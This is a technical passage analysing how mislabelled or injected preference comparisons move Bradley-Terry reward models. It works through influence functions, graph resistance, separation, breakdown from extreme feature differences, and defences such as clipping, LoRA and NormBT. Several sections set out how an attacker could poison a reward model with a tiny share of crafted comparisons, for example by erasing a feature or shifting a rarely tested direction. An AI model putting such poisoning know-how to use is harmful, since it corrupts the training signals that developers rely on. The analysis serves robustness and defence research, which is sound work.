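At the fitted weights the gradients average to zero, so E[(y − p)x] = 0. Now let a share ε of the data consist of copies of one chosen comparison, with values x₀, y₀ and p₀. The condition becomes

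(1 − ε) E[(y − p)x] + ε(y₀ − p₀)x₀ = 0.

As ε grows from zero, the second term grows at the rate (y₀ − p₀)x₀, and the weights have to move to cancel it. When w moves by a small vector v, the average E[(y − p)x] changes by −Hv, where H = E[p(1 − p)xxᵀ]. The two changes cancel when Hv equals ε(y₀ − p₀)x₀. Dividing by ε and dropping the subscripts gives the influence function of a comparison:

IF = H⁻¹ (y − p)(φ(a) − φ(b)).

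Adding one comparison to a data set of n moves the weights by about 1/n of this.

The label part, y − p, lies between −1 and 1. It is close to zero when the annotator chose the response that the model already strongly favoured, and close to 1 in absolute value when the annotator chose the other one. The size of the feature difference is limited only by the range of the features. H measures how strongly the rest of the data constrain the weights. In a direction that few comparisons test, H is small and its inverse is large. Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, also names wrong labels and extreme inputs as the two sources of trouble for logistic regression in general.

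The formula also implies that an error on one prompt can change rewards on another. If two other responses have feature difference u, the reward gap between them moves by u·H⁻¹x(y − p)/n. For example, if the features include length, a wrong judgement between two medical answers of different lengths can change the reward gap between two poems of different lengths.

A penalty λ‖w‖² adds 2λ times the identity matrix to H, which limits how large H⁻¹ can be. The penalty also adds a small term, −2λH⁻¹w, to the influence function, and this term is the same for every comparison.

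### Flipping and dropping

Suppose a label changes from y to 1 − y. The comparison's contribution to the gradient condition changes from (y − p)x to (1 − y − p)x. The difference is x or −x, and p has cancelled. Flipping a label therefore moves the fit by

H⁻¹(φ(a) − φ(b))/n

towards the newly preferred response, whatever probability the model gave to the original label. Dropping the comparison removes (y − p)x, so its effect is proportional to how surprising the label was.

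In the example from the first section, 75 of 100 annotators prefer a to b. The only parameter is the reward gap, and n times H is 100 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 18.75.

| Change to the 75–25 record | Change in the gap by the formula | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one vote for a | −0.013 | −0.013 |
| Drop one vote for b | +0.040 | +0.041 |
| Flip one vote for a | −0.053 | −0.053 |
| Flip one vote for b | +0.053 | +0.054 |

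A developer who looks for important comparisons by dropping them one at a time will find the ones whose labels the model gave a low probability. This helps with errors already in the data. If a label is wrong and the model gave it a probability of 5%, dropping the comparison has 95% of the effect of correcting it. But the search is a poor measure of how much damage a future flip could do. Dropping a comparison whose label had a probability of 95% has little effect, while flipping it has 20 times as much.

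Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, use the dropping formula to search language model leaderboards for the votes that decide the ranking. Their printed formula has an extra factor of p(1 − p), which the derivation above does not produce. This factor would make the most surprising comparisons appear to have little influence. For p = 0.98 and y = 0, it reduces the magnitude of the label part from 0.98 to about 0.02. Their findings do not depend on the factor, because they refit the model without the selected votes before reporting that a ranking has changed.

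They also describe a more accurate version of the dropping formula for comparisons with high leverage. Dropping a comparison also removes its contribution to the curvature, so the fit moves further than the original formula predicts. Dividing that formula by 1 − h corrects for this, where h = p(1 − p)xᵀH⁻¹x/n is the comparison's leverage. A flip needs no correction at this level of approximation, because the second derivative does not depend on the label.

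### Carrying over the kernel bound

The bound for kernel pairwise learners extends easily to a Bradley-Terry fit in which a fixed share of the comparisons is bad. Let every response's feature vector have length at most 1, so that ‖k‖ = 1 in Christmann and Zhou's sense. The difference between two feature vectors then has length at most 2. The fitted function f minimises the average logistic loss over comparisons plus λ‖f‖².

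The representer inequality still holds, with averages over comparisons in place of averages over pairs of items. It limits ‖f_P − f_Q‖ to 1/λ times the change in the average of hx between P and Q, where h is the slope of the loss at f_P, at most 1 in size. If Q replaces a share ε of P with arbitrary comparisons, only that share of the average changes. Each affected vector hx has length at most 2 before and after, so the average moves by at most 4ε, and

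‖f_P − f_Q‖ ≤ 4ε/λ.

For ε = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the reward function moves by at most 0.4 in norm, so any reward difference moves by at most twice that, 0.8. A shift of 0.8 can change the predicted preference between two responses from 50–50 to 69–31. If a developer then optimises a language model fully against the reward with β = 0.1, the same shift multiplies the odds between the two responses by e⁸, or about 3,000.

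Like its counterpart, the bound is loose. The sharper inequality from the previous section, with 1/(2λ) in place of 1/λ, halves the two figures to 0.2 and 0.4. If the corruption only flips labels, each affected vector changes by exactly one feature difference, which halves them again to 0.1 and 0.2. If an attacker instead injects the same share of comparisons with feature differences of length 2, all in a direction that no clean comparison tests, the reward difference along that direction rises from zero to 0.095.

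This transfer makes several assumptions:

- The features are bounded, and they stay fixed while the learner fits the weights. A neural reward model learns its features as well, so the result does not apply to it directly.
- The loss is convex with a slope of at most 1. The logistic loss qualifies, and Gensler and Christmann include a version of it among their examples, with labels that come from the sign of the difference between two items' grades.
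- λ is positive and fixed, and the optimiser reaches the minimum. For software that writes the penalty as (λ/2)‖f‖², the bound is 8ε/λ.
- ε counts comparisons, not items, so the doubling that arises when a learner forms its own pairs is absent.

The inequality compares two fits and holds for any data set in which a share ε of the comparisons changes, even if the changes are related. A developer needs independence between comparisons to convert an error rate for single judgements into a value of ε, and to say how the fit varies over repeated samples. One bad annotator among 50, as in the first section, makes ε 0.02 and raises the bound on the norm from 0.4 to 8.

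The minimum exists here without the shifted losses used in the kernel theory, because the labels are 0 or 1 and the loss at f = 0 is always log 2.

### Separate scores and effective resistance

Without a penalty, the bound doesn't limit how far one comparison can move the fit, and the effect depends on H. H is easiest to interpret when each item has its own score and no features are shared, as on a leaderboard. The feature vector of item i then has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so the feature difference for a comparison of i and j has a 1 and a −1 in those positions and zeros elsewhere.

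Let n_ij be the number of comparisons between i and j, and p_ij the fitted probability that i wins. Adding up the second derivatives gives nH, whose off-diagonal entries are −c_ij, where

c_ij = n_ij p_ij (1 − p_ij).

Each diagonal entry is the sum of the weights c_ij for that item. The matrix is a weighted graph Laplacian whose nodes are the items, with an edge of weight c_ij between each pair that annotators have compared.

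The Laplacian has no ordinary inverse, because adding a constant to every score changes nothing. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) removes this freedom by requiring the scores to sum to zero, and Huang and colleagues fix one item's score at zero. Either choice gives the same score gaps.

The same matrix describes an electrical network in which each edge is a resistor with conductance c_ij. If one unit of current enters at i and leaves at j, the node voltages solve the same equations as the score changes after a flip in favour of i. The voltage difference between i and j is the effective resistance R_ij, so the flip raises i's score relative to j's by about R_ij. No other score gap changes by more than that. Dropping a comparison corresponds to a smaller current, of size |y − p|.

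If two items split 100 comparisons evenly, the conductance between them is 100 × ¼ = 25 and the resistance is 0.04. With four comparisons, also split evenly, the resistance is 1.

| Record before | Record after one flip | Gap before | New gap by the formula | Actual new gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 51–49 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2–2 | 3–1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 3–1 | 4–0 | 1.10 | 2.43 | infinite |

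Resistances in a chain add up. Suppose annotators compare a with b 100 times and b with c 100 times, with even results. The resistance between a and c is then 0.08. Parallel routes lower the resistance. If one annotator also compares a with c directly, flipping that judgement moves the gap between their scores by only about 0.08, because the comparisons through b also constrain it. One flipped judgement therefore has little effect on a pair with few direct comparisons if many indirect ones connect it. The effect can be large when an item has few comparisons in total, or when only a few comparisons join two groups of items.

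If the graph is connected, the comparisons' leverages add up to the number of items minus one. With 100 items and 10,000 comparisons, all between evenly matched items, the average flip moves the gap between its two items by 4 × 99/10,000, or about 0.04. A flip in a sparse part of the graph can move the gap far more.

If the model is correct, the resistance R_ij is also the large-sample variance of the estimated gap between items i and j. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a similar result for the whole graph. When annotators compare each neighbouring pair many times, the best achievable relative error in the items' qualities scales with the square root of the graph's resistance, up to logarithmic factors.

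A flip therefore moves a gap by the square of the gap's standard error. If two items split 100 comparisons evenly, the standard error is 0.2 and a flip moves the gap by 0.04, so five flips in the same direction move it by one standard error. With 10,000 comparisons, it takes 50 flips, which is 0.5% of the comparisons instead of 5%. As data accumulate, the reported uncertainty falls, and a smaller rate of one-sided error is enough to shift the gap by more than that uncertainty.

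### Separation and Ford's condition

The gap in the table is infinite because the loss on a 4–0 record keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. *Evaluability of paired comparison data in stochastic paired comparison models* (2025) stresses that when the likelihood has no maximum, there are no estimated strengths and no ranking to report.

All the estimates in a Bradley-Terry fit are finite if and only if the items cannot be divided into two groups such that one group's items won every comparison between the groups. The condition also fails if the items can be divided into two groups with no comparisons between them. Ford found this condition in 1957, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) restates it.

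Butler and Whelan's test uses an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. If a path of arrows leads from i to j and another leads back, the fitted probability that i beats j lies strictly between 0 and 1. If there is a path only from i to j, the fitted probability is 1. If there is no path either way, the data do not determine the probability. Butler and Whelan note that when a fitting routine reaches its iteration limit, it is usually because some estimates do not exist. A developer who stops such a routine early gets finite scores, but their size depends on when it stopped.

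One corrupted comparison can make finite estimates infinite or infinite estimates finite. Suppose a beats b ten times out of ten, b beats c ten times out of ten, and a beats c in their only comparison. All three estimated gaps are infinite. If someone flips the last label, the wins form a cycle and the gaps become finite, with a 2.21 above b, b 2.21 above c, and a 4.42 above c. The flip changes b's estimated gaps to a and c even though b was not in the flipped comparison.

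A penalty on the two scores keeps the gap between them finite. With λ = 0.01, the gaps for the records 2–2, 3–1 and 4–0 are 0, 1.04 and 3.36. The second flip still moves the gap by more than 2 because four comparisons are very little data.

Reward-model data would nearly always fail Ford's condition if each response had its own score. Many prompts have a single comparison between two responses that appear nowhere else, so the record is 1–0 and the estimated gap between their scores is infinite. Shared features help because they let comparisons on different prompts contradict each other. The estimate is then infinite if some change of the weights raises the chosen response's reward relative to the rejected one's in at least one comparison and lowers it in none. Such a change always exists if the feature differences are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as comparisons.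 Only a penalty or early stopping then keeps the rewards finite.

### Extreme feature differences drive the weights to zero

When a reward model scores responses from shared features, the feature difference in a comparison can vary in size, whereas separate scores for each response keep it fixed. Suppose a model with one feature is fitted to 1,000 comparisons with feature difference 1, and the response with more of the feature wins 73.1% of them. The fitted weight is 1. We then add one mislabeled comparison with a much larger feature difference, in which the response with far more of the feature loses.

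| Feature difference of the mislabelled comparison | Weight by the influence formula | Weight after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | −4.09 | −0.001 |

One mislabeled comparison among 1,001 can remove the feature from the reward model. With the correct label, the same comparison would have had almost no effect, because the model already gave that outcome a probability near 1.

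The formula is very inaccurate for the last row because it keeps the label part fixed at its initial value, close to 1 in size, while the weight moves. When the weight is near zero, the model no longer gives the bad label a tiny probability, so the label part shrinks to 0.23, where the 1,000 clean comparisons balance it. The weight therefore stops near zero even though the influence function is unbounded.

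*The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* (Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck, 2002) proves that if a logistic regression estimate is finite, adding a fixed number of outliers cannot make it arbitrarily large, however extreme they are. This contradicts an earlier paper's claim. Outliers can, however, bring all the slopes arbitrarily close to zero, and 2d of them are enough for d features. The share of bad data needed for this kind of breakdown therefore tends to zero as the data set grows.

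The proof places two outliers with opposite labels at the same distant point on each feature's axis. Any sizeable weight on that feature makes one of the two labels extremely improbable, so the fitted weight is close to zero. For a reward model, the equivalent is two annotators disagreeing about a pair with an extreme feature difference. In the example above, two such comparisons with a feature difference of 1,000 reduce the weight from 1 to 0.0005, which can happen even if both annotators were careful.

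With 4,096 features, the construction takes 8,192 comparisons, or 0.8% of a million. An attacker may need far fewer. If the clean feature differences are spread evenly in all directions, a single sufficiently extreme mislabelled comparison that points along the true weights is enough.

Croux and colleagues also try this on a 1947 data set, with 39 observations of whether the blood vessels in a person's skin constricted after the person breathed in. The fitted slopes for the volume and rate of breathing are 5.22 and 4.63. Adding one observation with very low values and the label "constricted" drives both slopes towards zero, and the share of observations that the model classifies correctly can fall close to 50%, no better than guessing. They point out that this failure is hard to detect because the standard errors give no sign of it, whereas they go to infinity when the estimates do.

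The theorem covers only added data. Replacing data, for example by flipping labels, can still make the estimate infinite, as when one flipped label turns a 3–1 record into 4–0. Croux and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Christmann that the number of replacements needed to do this depends only on how much the two kinds of outcome overlap in the sample, and is the same for every sensible estimator. A 51–49 record requires 49 replacements.

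An extreme comparison is also much less effective at creating a preference than at destroying one. Suppose the 1,000 clean comparisons split evenly, so that the weight starts at zero, and an attacker adds one comparison in which the response with more of the feature wins. For a feature difference of 1,000, the influence formula predicts a weight of 2. The refitted weight is only 0.006, because even a tiny weight is enough to fit the new comparison, which then has little further effect. No choice of feature difference lets the attacker raise the weight above about 0.033.

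This protection depends on clean comparisons that test the feature. If none do, a single comparison separates the data along that feature, and the fitted weight is infinite unless the fit includes a penalty.

### Near-certain preferences

Even with harmless features and plentiful data, a flip can have a large effect if the fitted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The conductance of a pair is n_ij p_ij(1 − p_ij), so a hundred comparisons split 99–1 have a resistance of about 1, compared with 0.04 for an even split. A lopsided result shows which response is better but gives only an imprecise estimate of how much better.

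*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) studies how strong preferences affect predictions for pairs that nobody has compared. Under the Bradley-Terry model, score gaps add, so the odds that i beats j equal the odds that i beats k times the odds that k beats j. If i almost always beats k and k almost always loses to j, those odds are the product of a very large number and a very small one.

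Suppose j has beaten k in 98 of 100 comparisons, and consider three possible records of i against k.

| Record of i against k | Implied probability that i beats j |
|---|---|
| 98–2 | 0.50 |
| 99–1 | 0.67 |
| 100–0 | 1 |

Changing one label in a hundred turns an even match into a sizable advantage, and changing another turns that advantage into certainty. If both records had been 50–50, flipping one label would have moved the implied probability by only 0.01.

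Xu and Kankanhalli measure this sensitivity as the rate at which one probability changes with another. For the Bradley-Terry model the rate is

p_ij(1 − p_ij) / (p_ik(1 − p_ik)),

which is about 22 at the 99–1 record. They prove that it can be arbitrarily large, and that the same is true of any model in which the probability is a smooth, symmetric and increasing function of the score gap. In their own example, a fitted probability of 0.9801 instead of 0.99 for i over k brings i's chance against j down to 0.50, while 0.9999 brings it up to 0.995. (They print 0.96 for the second figure, but their formula gives 0.995.)

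High rates are rare if we draw the two known probabilities uniformly at random. The paper's formula for the area then gives a rate above 2 in about 7% of cases and above 10 in about 0.3%. But real preferences are not uniform, and comparisons between a good answer and a terrible one will often be near-certain.

Part of the effect comes from measuring in probabilities. Going from 0.99 to 0.9999 is a small change in probability, but it doubles the score gap from 4.6 to 9.2. Probability is still the relevant scale for corrupted data, because a 1% error rate acts on the share of votes rather than the score.

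They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct by direct preference optimisation on synthetic preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In every data set, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time, and no example compared the first with the third. The second animal's share of wins against the third varied across the data sets from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The trained models' preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 over comparatively small changes in the training data. But some of the large swings fell outside the regions where the theory predicts them, which the authors tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to optimisation difficulties. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that such swings occur than that the theory correctly predicts where they occur.

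According to Xu and Kankanhalli, developers can either represent strong preferences and accept the sensitivity, or weaken them and lose information. They also suggest collecting rankings of three or more responses, since the sensitive region is smaller for the probability of a whole ranking. However, the two regions are not fully comparable, because a whole ranking usually has a lower probability than a single pairwise preference, which leaves less room for absolute changes. A more direct remedy is to compare i with j. In the example above, the resistance between them is about 1.5, and ten direct comparisons that agree with the implied probability of 0.67 would reduce it to about 0.35.

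## Unbounded features in neural reward models

The bound on a Bradley-Terry fit assumed that every response's feature vector has length at most 1 and stays fixed while the learner fits the weights. If the developer of a neural reward model freezes the network and trains only the final score layer, the features stay fixed and their length has a limit, though a large one. If the developer trains the whole network, the features change during training and nobody knows a limit in advance.

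### A frozen network with a linear score layer

A transformer represents each token as a vector, called the hidden state, and updates it layer by layer. If only the score layer is trained, its weights are w, and the feature vector φ(a) is h(a), the final hidden state of the response's last token.

The length of h(a) depends on the network's last normalisation layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the models that use RMSNorm, which computes

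RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √((1/d) Σ x_i²).

Here d is the width of the hidden state, and ⊙ multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain γ_i. If all the gains are 1, the output has length √d for any text. Otherwise its length is at most √d times the largest gain. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) describes the outputs as points on an ellipsoid that depends only on the layer's parameters. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. It also adds a learned offset, which raises the limit by the offset's length. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) finds that the subtraction hardly matters in practice, because hidden states have almost no component in the direction it removes.

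The position of the normalisation layer matters too. In most current designs, each block normalises its input but adds its output to the unnormalised running total. This total can grow, so h(a) is bounded only if a final normalisation layer follows the last block. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes such a layer just before the output head, and a score layer replacing that head would receive normalised vectors.

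For a width of 4,096 and gains of 1, ‖k‖ is 64, and the hidden states of two responses can be up to 128 apart. Real gains can make these values larger. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports measured hidden-state lengths of 174 to 186 in reward models built on Qwen2.5-3B and 91 to 93 in those built on Llama-3.2-3B. With gains of 1, these models' widths would give lengths of only 45 and 55, respectively.

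The sharper bound from the previous section here limits the movement of a reward gap to 4‖k‖²ε/λ. A cruder limit, for comparison, comes from the length of w. The penalised loss at the minimum cannot exceed its value at w = 0, which is log 2, so ‖w‖ is at most √(log 2/λ) whatever the data. The table gives both limits for ‖k‖ = 64 and 0.1% corrupted comparisons.

| λ | Largest movement by the contamination bound | Largest movement between any two data sets |
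|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 213 |
| 0.01 | 1,638 | 2,131 |
| 0.0001 | 163,840 | 21,313 |

At λ = 0.01 the contamination bound is barely informative, and at 0.0001 it is looser than a bound that assumes nothing about the corruption. It is so loose because making the features 64 times longer has the same effect as dividing λ by 64². A penalty of 0.01 on these hidden states is therefore equivalent to 0.0000024 on features of length 1. A developer can't fix this by setting λ to 1, because the score layers that Hong and colleagues trained have length close to 1, and at that length the penalty alone would exceed log 2.

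The normalisation layer still prevents some of the damage. In the previous section, one mislabelled comparison erased a feature because its feature difference was 1,000 times the usual one. In Hong and colleagues' plots, typical differences stay below about 40 for the Qwen model and 50 for the Llama model, and the largest possible differences are roughly 360 and 185. No feature difference can therefore be hundreds of times longer than the typical one. But the ratio can be much larger in a single direction. If clean responses differ by only 0.1 along some rare feature, a difference of 100 along it is still within the limit, if an attacker can find text that produces it.

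Privacy research uses the same limit because differential privacy requires that no single record change the result of training much. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) derives a uniform limit on each comparison's gradient when only the score head is trained.

### Gradients as features

When the developer trains every weight, a small change δ in the weights θ changes the reward by about δ·∇r(a), where ∇r(a) is the gradient of the reward with respect to all the weights. This gradient replaces the feature vector in the influence formula, so the feature difference becomes ∇r(a) − ∇r(b). The inner product of two gradients is called the neural tangent kernel. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) relies on a theorem that this kernel stays constant during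 training if the layers are infinitely wide. The kernel changes in a network of finite width.

Normalisation layers do not limit the length of these gradients. By the chain rule, the gradient for an early weight is the signal entering that weight multiplied by the sensitivity of the reward to the signal leaving it. Normalisation limits the incoming signal, but the sensitivity is a product of terms from all the later layers. For example, if ten layers each multiply their input by a weight c, the reward is r = c¹⁰x and the gradient has length √10 c⁹|x|. Raising c from 1 to 1.1 multiplies this length by about 2.4 for the same input.

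Normalisation can even lengthen a gradient. Halving the length of the vector entering RMSNorm leaves the output unchanged but doubles the output's sensitivity to that vector. In attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, sensitivity also depends on the length of the text. Castin and colleagues prove that an attention layer's sensitivity to its inputs can grow with the square root of the number of tokens. On real text in BERT and GPT-2, they measured growth closer to the fourth root. Making a response 16 times as long could therefore about double each attention layer's sensitivity, or raise it up to fourfold if someone wrote the response for that purpose.

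For fixed weights, the gradient norm has a maximum, because a finite context window allows only finitely many texts. But there are too many texts to search, and the maximum changes at every training step, including the steps that corrupted comparisons influence. The kernel theorems need a constant bound that does not depend on the training data.

### What takes the place of λ

Developers who train the whole network usually limit the fit by means other than an explicit penalty λ‖f‖². Of these, early stopping has the most developed theory. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares gradient descent stopped at time t to a fit with a squared penalty of strength 1/t. The early-stopped fit has at most 1.69 times the risk of the penalised one. This bound concerns accuracy under squared loss, whose slope is unbounded, so it gives no limit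 on influence.

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) bounds how far changing one of n training examples can move the weights learned by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on one randomly chosen example at a time. The proof compares two runs whose data sets differ only in that example. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small, steps on shared examples never push the two runs apart. Each step has a 1/n chance of using the example that differs, which adds at most 2αL to the distance between the runs, where α is the step size and L is the largest gradient norm that any example can produce. The expected distance between the final weights is therefore at most (2L/n) Σα.

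If a share ε of the comparisons differs, the same argument gives 2Lε Σα. For a linear score layer, L is 2‖k‖, and the sharper bound for a penalised fit is Lε/λ. The two bounds agree when λ = 1/(2Σα), so the sum of the step sizes acts like an inverse penalty, much as in the least-squares result. Early stopping can therefore replace the penalty, but the features must still be bounded because L appears in both bounds. Hardt and colleagues also give a weaker result for non-convex losses, which restricts the step sizes and the number of steps and still needs a finite L.

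Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) prove in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* that a neural network fits the correct labels early in training and practically ignores the wrong ones. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss on inputs of length 1 that fall into well-separated clusters. If the labels are −1 and 1, up to a quarter of those in each cluster may be wrong. The authors also trained a four-layer network on handwritten digits after randomly reassigning half the labels. With early stopping, the network still assigned nearly all the training images to their true classes.

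The condition on each cluster is a serious restriction for preference data, because corrupting 0.1% of all comparisons may be enough to corrupt every comparison on a rare topic. Early training then has no correct labels on that topic to fit first.

Weight decay most resembles λ but does much less to limit the influence of a bad comparison. AdamW, the optimiser behind most language model training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Xie and Li (2024) prove in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if AdamW converges when each step uses all the data, it reaches a stationary point of the original loss, with the size of each weight capped at 1 divided by the decay factor. A decay factor of 0.01 gives a cap of 100. In a score layer with a weight vector of width 4,096 and length 1, a typical weight is about 0.016, so the cap has no effect and adds no curvature to resist a bad comparison.

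Real training runs also end long before weight decay can have much effect. Hong and colleagues trained their 3B models on 51,200 comparisons in batches of 128, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.000003. Over 400 such steps, a decay factor of 0.01 would shrink the weights by about six parts in a million.

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a threshold C. Developers usually clip the average gradient of a batch, which limits the size of each update but not one comparison's share of it. If one comparison in a batch of 128 has an enormous gradient, the clipped update points almost entirely in that gradient's direction.

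Clipping each comparison's gradient separately provably limits how far w can move when the score layer is linear. *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) reports a 2020 result by Song and colleagues that the clipped gradients are the gradients of another convex loss. For a Bradley-Terry fit, the slope of this loss is at most C divided by the length of the feature difference. The representer inequality then limits the movement of w to Cε/λ, with no assumption about the features. In the earlier example of 1,000 clean comparisons and one mislabelled comparison with a feature difference of 1,000, clipping at C = 1 changes the fitted weight from −0.001 to 0.995.

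Clipping protects against extreme pairs more than against ordinary wrong labels. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) cites a finding by Menon and colleagues that gradient clipping alone does not make neural networks robust to label noise. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) explains that on a linear model, outliers still influence the gradient under the clipped loss. A flipped label on a typical pair may also produce a gradient below the threshold, which clipping does not change.

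Some experiments are more favourable to clipping. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) studies training that estimates gradients from changes in the loss. With 30% of labels randomised, the clipped model reached 73.7% test accuracy, higher than the unclipped model. Clipping affected the mislabelled examples more often because their estimated gradients were larger. The advantage lasted until about half the labels were corrupted. *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping* (2023) finds that clipping at a constant threshold also resists corruption in linear regression, but converges slowly.

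Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large weight matrix and learns a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices of rank r. This reduces the number of directions in which corrupted data can change the network. With the standard initialisation, a rank of 8 and a width of 4,096, the matrix AᵀA in the kernel keeps 8 directions at about a third of full strength and removes the rest.

Liang and colleagues compare LoRA with full training in the limit of infinite width, assuming that only one layer differs. Their analysis and experiments suggest that LoRA is more resistant to backdoor attacks, in which a hidden trigger changes the output, but more vulnerable to poisoning that aims to lower overall accuracy. Because LoRA can change the weights in fewer directions, clean data also has fewer ways to outweigh corrupted data. The analysis does not bound the influence of a single comparison under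 either method.

### Growth of the feature differences during training

Hong and colleagues show how the features change when the whole network learns. They write the reward as the product of the length of w, the length of the hidden state h(a), and the cosine of the angle between them. After training, the length of w was between about 0.98 and 1.005, close to its initial value. The network must therefore widen reward gaps by moving the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses apart or by aligning their difference with w. The average difference grew steadily over an epoch, and the distribution developed a long tail of very large values.

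Feature differences can grow during training even with a normalisation layer. The layer keeps the length of hidden states nearly fixed, but the states start out in a narrow region and can move far apart by turning in different directions. A comparison's leverage therefore depends partly on training, since a feature difference that is modest at the start may become large later.

To restrain this, they add batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), which penalises the square of the mean reward in each batch. They argue that BSR acts most strongly on extreme rewards because its gradient is proportional to each response's own reward. But the gradient of the penalty they define is proportional to the batch mean and is the same for every response. The gradient they give is that of a different penalty, on the average squared reward. As defined, BSR does not penalise a pair with rewards of 50 and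 −50, so it cannot limit reward gaps directly. The measured results don't depend on this explanation.

An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied all the labels for those measurements. The test sets included new prompts and responses from four language models absent from the training data. The Qwen2.5-3B reward model's agreement with ArmoRM's rankings, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relation), fell from 0.705 on new prompts to 0.587 when the response models were also new. BSR raised the second figure to 0.611. For Llama-3.2-3B, BSR raised the corresponding figure from 0.609 to 0.631.

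With an 8B model and a stronger data set, BSR mostly shifted accuracy from easy pairs to hard ones. On RM-Bench, a test with subtle differences between responses, a BSR weight of 0.01 raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% and lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. A language model trained against a reward model with a BSR weight of 0.001 won 9.02% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 instead of 8.41%, and its answers were 39% shorter.

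None of these experiments corrupted any labels. "Robustness" here means accuracy on unfamiliar text, which is valuable but doesn't show how a bad comparison would change the reward model.

### Normalising by representation distance

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, intervene on each comparison instead of the batch. They decompose the length of a comparison's gradient as

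‖∇ loss‖ ≤ (1 − σ(r(a) − r(b))) × K‖h(a) − h(b)‖,

where a is the preferred response. They call the first factor the prediction error and ‖h(a) − h(b)‖ the representation distance. For the score layer alone, K is 1 and the two sides are equal. For the whole network, K depends on the length of w and on an assumption that responses with similar hidden states also have similar derivatives of those states.

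In their tests, the correlation between representation distance and the full gradient difference is 0.93 for gemma-2b-it. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it is 0.68 at the start and 0.93 after some training. Representation distance is a good enough proxy for rebalancing ordinary data, but it does not supply the missing bound, because an attacker can look for cases where the two diverge.

NormBT is meant to correct the Bradley-Terry loss for learning too little from pairs that look alike. If two programs differ by one wrong variable, for example, the model may receive a weak update even when it ranks them incorrectly. NormBT multiplies each comparison's loss by μ/‖h(a) − h(b)‖, where μ is a running average of the distances. Training treats this weight as a constant, so no comparison can have a gradient longer than μ at the score layer.

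The table shows their results on RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons, for gemma-2b-it trained on 80,000 comparisons.

| Training method | Accuracy on reasoning (%) | Average over four categories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry loss | 75.4 | 72.3 |
| with BSR | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| with LayerNorm before the score layer | 73.2 | 72.3 |
| with gradient clipping | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| NormBT | 80.7 | 73.6 |

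LayerNorm leaves the average score unchanged, which fits the account above, because it equalises the lengths of the hidden states but not the distances between them. Across two base models and two data sets, NormBT raised the average score by 1.2 to 1.7 points and the reasoning score by 3.3 to 7.6. In a repeat with five random seeds and half the data, the reasoning score rose by 5.2 points, with a reported error of 2.1, and the other categories changed by about half a point or less. Xie and colleagues did not corrupt labels either.

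### The cost of discarding distance

In the example with one extreme mislabelled comparison, NormBT restores the fitted weight to 0.995, the same as clipping. But it also amplifies the influence of very similar pairs, whose labels may be nearly random. Suppose the data include, in place of the extreme comparison, 100 near-duplicate pairs with a feature difference of 0.01, and by chance the response with more of the feature wins only 40 of them. These pairs lower the weight by 0.0005 under the ordinary loss and by 0.05 under NormBT. Xie and colleagues warn of this risk and note that their data sets are curated, with equally rated pairs removed.

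Distance also indicates how different two responses are, which matters most when the model predicts a preference. If a reward model divided every feature difference by its length, a slightly better response and a far better one in the same direction would have the same predicted chance of winning. Hong and colleagues tried a related idea, dividing the reward gap by √(r(a)² + r(b)²) during training. The result cannot exceed √2, so the model cannot assign any preference a probability above about 80%. This version did worst of the five methods in every test, for all four models. NormBT avoids the problem by changing only the weight of each comparison, not the reward formula.

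Reweighting still wastes some clean data. Suppose half the comparisons have a feature difference of 0.5 and half have 2, the Bradley-Terry model is correct, and the true weight is 1. Weighting by inverse distance gives less weight to the larger differences, which are more informative. This raises the variance of the fitted weight by 52%, so a developer would need 52% more comparisons for the same precision.

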